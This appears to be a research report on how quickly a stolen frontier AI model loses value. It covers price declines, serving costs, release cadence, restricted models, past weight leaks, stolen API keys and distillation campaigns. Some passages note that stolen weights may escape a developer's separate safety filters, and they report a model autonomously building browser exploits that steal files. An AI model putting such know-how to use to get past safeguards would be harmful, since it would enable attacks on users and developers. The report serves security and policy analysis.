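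Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, and has withdrawn an earlier result on it. In the three current versions of the calculation, the logarithm of the price rises by 0.31 a year from April 2025, rises by 0.79 a year from September 2025, and falls by 0.48 a year from March 2026. All three margins of error include zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. These series are not evidence either way on whether tasks stopped getting cheaper.

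### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI and Gundlach's team track the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu's index covers all models on sale, including those that cost more than others that perform as well. When Gundlach's team put all models back into their sample, the yearly price drop shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on the science questions and from 11.7-fold to 7-fold in mathematics.

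The level of skill matters even more. In the same study, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on the science questions and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Zhu also calculated that the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell about 1.6-fold a year, close to the rate for the lowest-scoring group in the other study. With the cut-off raised to the top quarter, it fell 2.3-fold a year.

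The two figures also cover different periods. Epoch AI's older study uses prices only up to February 2025, so its median of 50 covers the first years of a new market, while Zhu's figure includes the months in 2026 when prices were flat.

Gundlach and colleagues think the growing use of tokens is another reason why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI had checked for this and found that the cost of running whole benchmarks fell at a similar pace to the price per token. Where the two differed most, the cost fell 200-fold a year and the price 400-fold. But Epoch AI's study did not include reasoning models, so the check provides little evidence about them.

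A seller of stolen access has to match the price of the cheapest model that does the same work, so studies that track the cheapest model's price are the better guide. The two that measure the price of whole tasks found that it fell roughly 5-fold to 13-fold a year. A stolen frontier model also starts at the top of the capability range, where prices have fallen fastest. But Epoch AI warns that developers may have trained models to do well on these benchmarks, in which case the stolen copy would hold its price for longer than these rates imply.

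### Half-lives for a frozen model

If prices fall by a factor of k each year, a price that starts at P is P / k^t after t years. It has halved when k^t = 2, so the half-life in months is

12 × ln 2 / ln k

If prices fall 5-fold a year, they halve in about 5.2 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 5). They halve in 3.6 months if the yearly fall is 10-fold, and in 2.1 months if it is 50-fold. Zhu's figure of a 40 per cent fall a year gives a halving time of about 16 months, but it is a market average, not the fall in price of the cheapest equally capable model.

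The seller's costs fall as well. Gundlach and colleagues split the price fall into parts, using an estimate that the same amount of computing gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year. More recent chip data support that figure. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. Over roughly nine years, that works out to a 33 per cent fall in the price of computing each year.

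On the science questions, the 5.3-fold yearly fall breaks down approximately as follows:

- Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4.
- Shrinking profit margins account for about 1.15. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its margins low, and prices for open-weight models fell a little more slowly than prices overall.
- Better methods account for the remaining 3.2, including better training data and designs that need less computing for each answer.

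A thief who rents newer chips benefits fully from cheaper hardware. Better methods help much less, because most of them produce new models that are cheaper to run. The thief can use improved serving software, but the stolen model still needs about as much computing per token as when it was stolen. Smaller margins only reduce what the thief can charge.

The Heron example shows how much it helps to have cheaper hardware. The developer charges $10 a job, and the gang pays $4 to run one. The table lists how long the market price of Heron-level work takes to fall to the gang's cost.

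| Yearly fall in price | Half-life, in months | Months until price meets a fixed $4 cost | Months if the cost falls 30 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 13-fold | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 50-fold | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Cheaper hardware gives the gang two extra months at the slowest rate and about ten days at the fastest.

A single release can also take much of a stolen model's market at once. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model in April 2026, with GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model that OpenAI launched eleven weeks later at a fifth of the token price. In OpenAI's own results, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 tests of professional work and long tasks with software tools. But it lost on 14 of the 23 tests overall and was far worse at recalling details from long texts, scoring 41 per cent to GPT-5.5's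 82. Someone selling a stolen GPT-5.5 would have had to cut prices steeply for most office work, but not for work with very long documents.

### What running a frontier-size model takes

Developers of closed models don't publish how large those models are, so the best stand-in is a large open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, stored in a file of about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's configuration for running it uses 64 or more *accelerators*, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. A closed frontier model may be larger or smaller.

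The size of the file sets the minimum number of chips, because the weights have to sit in the accelerators' fast memory while the model runs. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, a common size in recent years, holds about a twentieth of the file. The chips also need memory for the text of every request in progress, and adding chips makes the model answer faster. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, but the model usually loses some quality. Kimi K3's file already uses only about 4.5 bits per weight, so there is little room to shrink it further.

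Renting 64 accelerators at an assumed $3 an hour each costs $192 an hour, or about $140,000 a month. The thief pays this whether the model answers one question or millions, so small operators have a high cost per answer.

The chips must read the relevant weights from memory to write each token of an answer. Reading them takes about as long for one user as for many, so a developer handles many users' requests together and spreads the cost over all of them. If the 64 chips can write 20,000 tokens a second when full, they produce 72 million tokens an hour at $2.67 per million. A gang with enough customers for only 500 tokens a second pays the same rent for 1.8 million tokens an hour, or $107 per million. OpenAI charged $30 per million written tokens for GPT-5.5, so on these invented figures the gang would need to use about 9 per cent of its capacity to bring its costs down to that price.

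The design of the largest models makes the problem worse. Kimi K3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token. All the parts must stay in memory, but with little traffic most of them are idle. Gundlach and colleagues note that sending tokens to the right parts and balancing the load between them make such models inefficient at small scale.

A large developer also has more ways to keep its chips busy, because it has customers in every time zone and can run its own research when demand is low. This saves a lot of money because most of the cost is fixed. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spread over five years, the upfront cost is more than eight times the operating cost, so an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one.

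A more recent stolen model usually costs more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. Efficient open models can need far less memory. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models.

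None of this would necessarily deter a thief who wants the model for private use. A state agency, for example, may already own thousands of suitable chips. But many criminals who could easily run a small open-weight model on a few chips could not afford $140,000 a month to run the stolen model.

### Who earns the money

According to a Linux Foundation study, closed providers took 96 per cent of model revenue from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models. One might have expected more customers to leave the expensive closed models if a model a few months behind were nearly as good for most purposes.

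Revenue understates how much people used the open models, because they were cheaper. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two papers that found open-weight models 70 to 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of equal ability. If that discount held across OpenRouter, a 4 per cent share of revenue would mean 12 to 29 per cent of usage. One of the two papers also found that open models' market share in one marketplace changed with their relative price and ability, so customers do switch.

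In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that six leading Chinese AI companies together earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This is only a rough proxy for how revenue divides between open and closed models, because some Chinese companies also sell closed models, and a company that publishes its weights earns nothing when somebody else hosts them. But it suggests that the leading closed developers kept most of the revenue through another year of strong open-weight releases.

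The best models are still valuable to their owners, even though competitors nearly match them on benchmarks. How much of that value a thief could capture depends on what customers are paying for. They may be paying for a small advantage in skill, which a stolen copy would also have until a better model comes out. But a thief could offer little of the value if they are paying for reliable service, legal certainty and software that already works with a particular model. The revenue shares don't show which explanation is right, and both are probably true of some customers.

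A stolen model also loses value once it is no longer the best. Kaliaperumal compared 15 settings of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models and found no reason to use the middle one, Terra. For every Terra setting, the cheaper Luna or the stronger Sol offered either more skill at no extra cost or the same skill for less. An ageing stolen model can end up in the same position, between a stronger successor and cheaper models, which are often open-weight. On the science questions in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the best choices at low and medium cost were open models, while most of those with the highest scores were closed.

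### What bond markets did

Investors' reactions to model releases might show how much they think open-weight models threaten the value of closed ones. Björkegren looked for a reaction in the US government bond market around 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. The study extends work by Andrews and Farboodi, who looked almost entirely at closed models and found that long-term bond yields fell around their release.

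Björkegren followed yields from 15 trading days before each release's announcement to 15 days after. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. For all releases together, the change was close to zero. Because many of the 30-day periods overlapped, Björkegren also ran a regression that separated the effects of neighbouring releases and allowed for the general trend in yields. It showed the same pattern with slightly larger changes, and corporate bonds moved similarly.

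The firmest results were the fall around closed releases and the difference between open and closed ones. In some tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Whether a model was open or closed mattered more than its score, its distance from the frontier or, for open models, whether it came from China.

Björkegren gives several possible explanations, including that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI and closed ones to concentrate them, and that companies borrow more to build their own systems when a new open model appears. The results also depend on the assumption that nothing else that moves bond yields tends to coincide with one type of release, and 47 events is a small sample for testing this.

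Bond yields reflect expectations about growth, inflation and borrowing across the whole economy, so they can't show how much the best closed model is worth or how fast it loses value. AI companies' share prices would be more informative. Björkegren found hints that shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases than around closed ones, especially in 2023 and 2024, but the data were too noisy to support a conclusion.

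## New releases, withheld models and open developers that stop publishing

Closed developers replace their best models so often that a thief who steals the world's best model will usually have the second best within two months. Epoch AI counted how long each model kept the highest score on its capabilities index. GPT-4 kept it for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the index had 17 leaders, and the median one stayed in first place for about seven weeks. o1 stayed there longest, for 98 days.

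Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, still had the highest score when Epoch AI published results with data up to August. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later raised the record to 169, and that Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on 9 November. If no other model led in between, Fable 5 and Astra held the lead for an average of eleven weeks each.

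A new leading model is often only slightly better than the one it replaces. In the August scores, the median new leader beat the old one by about two points, and four of the 17 did so by less than one. When margins are this small, recalculating the scores can change which model led. In June, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5, but in the later scores Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. Epoch AI now also estimates the chance that one model is better than another. It gives Astra only a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so someone with a stolen copy of Opus 5.5 might have had the best model in the world even though Astra ranked higher.

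According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times. That slightly overstates the rivalry, because in eight of those cases in the August scores, OpenAI overtook its own model.

### First place and the lead over free models

A stolen model that is no longer the best can still be far better than any free model. The table compares the five longest stays at the top after GPT-4's, except o1-mini's, with the catch-up times from Epoch AI's May 2026 scores.

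| Closed model | Months in first place | Months until an open-weight model passed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| o1 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| o3-pro | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

GPT-4 was the best model for most of the time open-weight developers took to match it, while GPT-5 was the best for less than a quarter of the time they took to match it. Five newer closed models had led the index before Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5, and the strongest of them was more than eight points above it.

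Only the last column matters for a group that no developer would accept as a customer. Both columns matter for a seller of stolen access, because customers who want the best model can leave after two months, while those who want a cheap one may stay until there is a free equivalent.

In July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and overtook four more models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No open-weight model had matched any of the four in May. Their leads had lasted 7.9, 7.1, 5.3 and 4.8 months respectively, counting to 16 July, the date Epoch AI gives for Kimi K3. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro still scored higher.

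### The copy stays as it was

When a developer updates its model, a stolen copy doesn't change. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about ten weeks, so a thief who had copied 5.1 would have missed the later improvements. Mythos is the same model as Fable, without some of Fable's safeguards.

| | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $40 |
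| Software engineering test (Fable), per cent | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Reading charts (Fable), per cent | 44.8 | 73.4 |
| Finding known software flaws again (Mythos), per cent | 78.3 | 89.6 |

The prices come from CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* and the scores from Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the new version writes up to 30 per cent faster. All the test results are Anthropic's own, and a company announcing an upgrade tends to pick the tests that improved most.

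Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was on a par with Fable 5.1, had come out five days before Fable 5.2. So within one week in November, a gang selling access to a stolen Fable 5.1 would have had to compete with a free equivalent and then with a better, cheaper version from the developer.

Over longer periods, a stolen copy falls far behind the best model. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the record on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the best model a year after the theft can handle tasks about seven times as long as the stolen copy can. Progress was even faster in the second half of 2026. Fable 5.2 scored about 11.5 points more than Fable 5 had five months earlier, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that its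 score is a single data point.

A thief is occasionally better off than a paying customer, because nobody else can withdraw the stolen copy. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. A stolen copy would have kept working during the suspension, while paying customers would have had to use another model.

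### The time between internal use and release

The catch-up times above start on the day of release, but an intruder can copy a model while only the developer's staff are using it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before possibly releasing them.

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026 and announced the model, with a *System Card* (2026), on 7 April, 42 days later. The weights of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, were due out around 28 August, 4.7 months after the announcement and 6.1 months after the first internal use. A thief who needed a month to set up the model would have had 3.7 months of advantage in writing exploits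 if they stole it on the day of the announcement, and 5.1 months if they stole it on the first day of internal use. The second figure assumes that the early version was as good as the one tested later, which it may not have been.

Other intervals were longer. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so the model existed at least 117 days before it went on sale. An open-weight model surpassed it 9.4 months after the release, or 13.2 months after the announcement. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. These intervals can't be averaged because they start at different stages of development, and a model fresh from its main training still lacks much of the later work that makes it useful. But they suggest that stealing a model early can add six weeks to several months to the time it keeps its value.

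An unreleased model isn't always better than the ones on sale, however. Webtekno reports that about a thousand copies of Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. An earlier Claude version that Anthropic had not released needed 11 days. Developers train many versions of a model before they finish a product, so a thief who takes one at random may get an intermediate version that is weaker than the product.

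AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that the gap between internal and public models could widen as AI speeds up research, and that developers may never release some important systems. Even if the delay before release stays the same, faster progress widens the gap. On Epoch AI's index, 42 days of progress amounts to 1.6 points at a rate of 14 points a year, and would amount to 3.2 points at twice that rate.

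If a developer never releases a model, the payoff window for a thief who steals it runs from when the thief finishes setting it up until another developer offers a model as good. Suppose the developer of Heron finishes Heron 2 and decides not to sell it. Until another developer matches Heron 2, even a thief with plenty of money and a clean reputation can't buy access to an equal model.

### Models that only a few people may use

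Restricted access falls between a normal release and no release. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer did not initially release to the public at all. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, partly because it feared a flood of spam, and published the weights nine months later. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to partners working on defence.

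Anthropic describes its next releases, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and at first only a few trusted partners could use it. By November, organisations with a legitimate purpose could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

In the simple model, stealing a released model saves a thief who could have bought access no more than the fees. Anyone could buy Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but a buyer who wanted to break into computers would not have got Mythos 5.2's skill at it, because requests that trigger Fable's cyber filter go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. If that filter is separate from the weights, a thief who stole Fable's weights would have something close to Mythos. That thief's advantage would last until an open-weight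 model could do the same work, however many people had paid for Fable.

Some of that work no longer needs a restricted model. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 do this for Firefox. It built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. The attacks were web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, so a stolen Mythos might still be useful against harder targets.

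Restricted access also gives defenders a newer model than the thief has. Webtekno reports that Anthropic's business customers can use a security tool to scan their own code with Mythos 5.2, without going through verification. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 found 14.4 per cent more vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1.

### When open developers keep their best models

Two of the companies that did most to make open-weight models popular have kept some of their best ones closed.

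Meta published its Llama models but released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, calling it "not suitable for open sourcing". Meta later promised to publish Spark's weights, and in August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model derived from Spark. Neither model's weights were available when RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* appeared later that summer. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists two flagships, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, as available only through Alibaba's service.

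These decisions probably prolonged at least one closed model's lead. No open-weight model matched Gemini 3 Pro until Kimi K3, 7.9 months later. In Epoch AI's June scores, Muse Spark was better than Gemini 3 Pro, so the lead would have ended after 4.6 months if Meta had published Muse Spark's weights in April. In the August scores, Muse Spark was half a point below Gemini 3 Pro, but Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, was half a point above it. Publishing Qwen3.7-Max's weights at release would have ended the lead after 6.0 months.

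Other companies have changed their terms without closing their models. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba put the largest version of Qwen 3.8 Max under a licence that limits commercial use, and a much smaller version under an ordinary open-source licence. A thief is unlikely to respect a licence, so these terms don't change how long a stolen model stays valuable for private use. They slightly help anyone selling access to a stolen model, because they make it harder for honest competitors to sell the free equivalent.

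A stolen model keeps its value longer when developers take longer to publish the weights of models they have announced. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days, while American developers have often taken a hundred or more, if they published at all. It thinks the delays are growing and are now mostly for commercial reasons, whereas safety reviews used to be the main cause.

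### If Beijing stopped the releases

Losing one open developer would not matter much. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 closed, Qwen 3.8 Max, which Epoch AI dates to 2 August, would have ended the same four leads 17 days later, provided Alibaba published the weights promptly. But both companies are Chinese, as are most developers of leading open-weight models, so the Chinese government could stop them all from publishing weights.

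Reuters reported in 2026 that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, including some not yet released. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* mentions the report and adds that there was no final policy. Sequoia invests in AI companies and wants American developers to let other Western firms train on their models' outputs, so dependence on China supports its argument, but the dependence is real. In July 2026, the nearest American rivals to Kimi K3 in Epoch AI's scores were Thinking Machines' two Inkling models. They scored about seven points lower, a gap of around six months at the usual rate of progress. Thinking Machines had also used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling.

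A ban would not take back published weights, so people who have Kimi K3.1 Pro's could still keep and share them. But the best free model would not improve until somebody outside China published a better one. Amazon Ergo suggests how long that might take. Raschka put it 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American open-weight developers stayed that far behind, the catch-up time would rise from about two months to nearly six.

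The effect would also depend on the thief. A criminal gang in Europe would lose its supply of new free models, so its stolen copy would stay useful for longer. A Chinese state agency could presumably go on using Chinese models, so its best alternative to the stolen model would keep improving as before.

An American ban on using Chinese models would do less to preserve a stolen model's value. The White House raised the idea of such a ban for US companies in late July 2026, and about a week later 235 companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. The thief's law-abiding US competitors would comply with a ban, but the thief could still download whatever Chinese developers published.

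### Why companies give models away

Whether the releases continue depends largely on what developers gain from them. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to infer this from 95 open-weight models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI had published by October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1, based on factors such as its licence and how much the developer disclosed about the training data. They then counted how many outside developers built on each model every month.

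Jamison and Yu assumed that each company chose the degree of openness at which a little more would cost as much as it brought in. The gains can come at once, for example from selling related services, or later, when the company uses what outside developers have learned to build a better successor. They estimated the costs, then worked out how much weight each kind of gain must have had to explain the companies' choices. The immediate gains covered less than half the costs, so most of the motive must have come from later gains. Only Alibaba showed a clear short-term benefit.

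The study also offers a reason why a developer might stop. In the estimates, the effect of openness on adoption is

6.453 − 14.923 × q

where q is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is positive for the median model, with a q of 0.169, and turns negative above about 0.43. The best model in the sample had a q of 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that small models attract developers who want to run and adapt them on their own machines, whereas few can do that with the largest ones, so openness is worth less to them. They also found that openness declined as models approached the frontier. Meta's decision to close Muse Spark, made after the period they studied, fits that pattern.

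Kimi K3.1 Pro does not fit this pattern, because Moonshot published it even though it had matched a closed model that was only two months old. The study also offers limited evidence about closing a model, because every model in its sample had published weights and the differences in openness came from licences, data and documentation. Jamison and Yu also largely left competition with closed models out of their calculation.

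RedMonk offers a simpler explanation, which is that companies publish weights to help sell something else. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, IBM sells consulting, and Alibaba sells cloud computing. China also subsidises its AI companies, partly through an $8 billion national fund. DeepSeek and Moonshot have less to sell alongside their models, so their releases may depend more on investors' patience and state support.

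Amazon's change of course shows how hard such decisions are to predict. In 2025 Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, told analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. Like Alibaba, Amazon earns money when customers rent its computers to run a model, whether or not they pay for the model itself.

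## What happened after earlier leaks and large-scale copying

An image model from the service NovelAI leaked in 2022, Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, nicknamed Miqu, leaked in 2024. Anyone could download the weights of all three from the internet.

| Model | Date of leak | What got out | Free successor | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | 6 October 2022 | Image model and code | No clear date | Unknown |
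| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Weights of a new language model | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 137 |
| Miqu | Confirmed 31 January 2024 | Compressed copy of an older language model | Llama 3, 18 April 2024 | 78 |

### Three public leaks

NovelAI sells AI-generated stories and anime-style pictures. Nearly eight weeks after the break-in, Anlatan, the company behind it, was still trying to get copies of its image model removed. In a takedown notice that GitHub published on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked the code-sharing site to remove a project that linked to the leaked software, along with 23 copies of that project. The company said it had caught the same user once before. Judging by its name, the project was a version for graphics cards with little memory, so its users were probably hobbyists with ordinary home computers.

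Hobbyists then retrained NovelAI's leaked model and blended it with others. Most anime-style models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open image model, reportedly descend from it. Many of NovelAI's free competitors were therefore altered versions of its own model, which makes it hard to say when a free model surpassed the original.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. A week later, a link to download them appeared on the message board 4chan. According to CyberScoop, someone filed a request to add the link to Meta's GitHub page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model, and reported that 4chan members claimed to be running the model on their own machines.

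Stanford researchers also used LLaMA early on to build Alpaca, a version that follows instructions. They withheld Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's terms while people with bad intentions used the leaked file.

Meta at first tried to get the leaked copies taken down, as Björkegren recounts, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. LLaMA remained the best free choice for at most the 137 days between its leak and that release, since another open model may have passed it sooner.

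Miqu appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access (post reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024), though some users had suspected that Mistral leaked it on purpose. Mensch said the file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. Mistral finished the main training on 27 September 2023, the day it released Mistral 7B, so the model was about four months old when it leaked.

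According to The Decoder, Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open model, in most early tests by users despite its age, and in one test it lost only to GPT-4. The table's assumption that Llama 3 was the first free model to surpass Miqu is a reasonable guess, not a measured result.

None of these cases was a secret theft of the leading closed model. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with researchers, and Mistral had a better model than Miqu on sale. A public leak also ends the advantage of whoever took the file at once, because everyone else's best alternative is now the same file. The 137 and 78 days measure how long the public found the leaked files useful, which may be quite different from how long a secret copy would have stayed valuable.

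### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2026. In the closest known incidents, developers lost code, conversations or access to a model.

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, but not the weights of the model it runs on. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, the company had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, but one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages. The leak revealed some of Anthropic's methods for building this kind of software, which a thief with only the weights would lack.

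In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises a Vox report, says OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data. It also describes how former US government staff who had founded a start-up got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in under 12 hours. Internal messages can reveal how a company trains its models, so an intruder could learn methods that remain useful after any one model is outdated.

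In 2025, an xAI employee posted a private key on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found that for two months, anyone with the key could have sent questions to unreleased models that xAI appeared to have built for Elon Musk's companies. The key did not give access to the weights, and xAI could end any access by cancelling it.

These cases don't establish that frontier weights are safe. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some employees had long considered its controls so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. A competent thief would also try to keep the theft secret, because the developer could respond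 if it noticed.

### Stealing access instead of the model

Criminals can sell access to a frontier model without having its weights. They break into companies' cloud accounts and take the keys that the companies use to reach AI models. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers investigated several such cases in 2026. One criminal made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges.

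That criminal was supplying Jet Night, a service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Jet Night has suffered several outages, probably because victims noticed the break-ins and cancelled their keys.

Someone selling access to a stolen model would find it hard to compete with Jet Night. At the assumed rent of $140,000 a month for 64 chips, a seller charging Jet Night's price would need more than 2,300 subscribers just to pay for the chips. Jet Night's suppliers make their victims pay for the computing, and they can offer a new model on the day it comes out. The stolen weights are still better for a buyer who needs a service that won't suddenly stop, or who wants to do something the developer's filters block, since stolen keys don't remove those filters.

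### How distillation copies a model's skills

An AI developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers instead of stealing the weights. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is the *teacher* and the developer's model is the *student*.

Suppose a rival wants its model to program as well as Heron, the closed model in the earlier examples. It sends Heron thousands of programming problems, collects the solutions and throws away those that don't work. It then trains its own model on the rest. The rival's model has different weights from Heron's, and possibly a different architecture, but it solves more problems of that kind than before.

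Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation is now commonly used to create such synthetic training data. This differs somewhat from the technique that Google researchers introduced in 2015, in which the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Those probabilities contain much more information than the answer alone, but a customer of a closed model usually sees only the text.

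The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and adjusts its weights to score better. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some developers used Claude to invent tens of thousands of tasks for this purpose, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. A student trained this way can become better than its teacher at some tasks.

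Distillation is an ordinary technique. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and academic researchers use it too. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service, often through false accounts.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms.

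None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign, about nine times February's total.

The US government added its own accusations the same month in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable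 5.

On 30 September, OpenAI said that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had found related activity across more than 15,000 users. It linked a core group of them to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites anonymous sources who say Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

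Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. In July, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

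Large-scale distillation almost certainly happened. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from research into industry. The specific accusations are harder to check. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would show the campaigns against Astra took place, and that similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other.

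The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic argues in its post that rapid Chinese progress, which might otherwise suggest that the restrictions don't work, depends in significant part on distillation.

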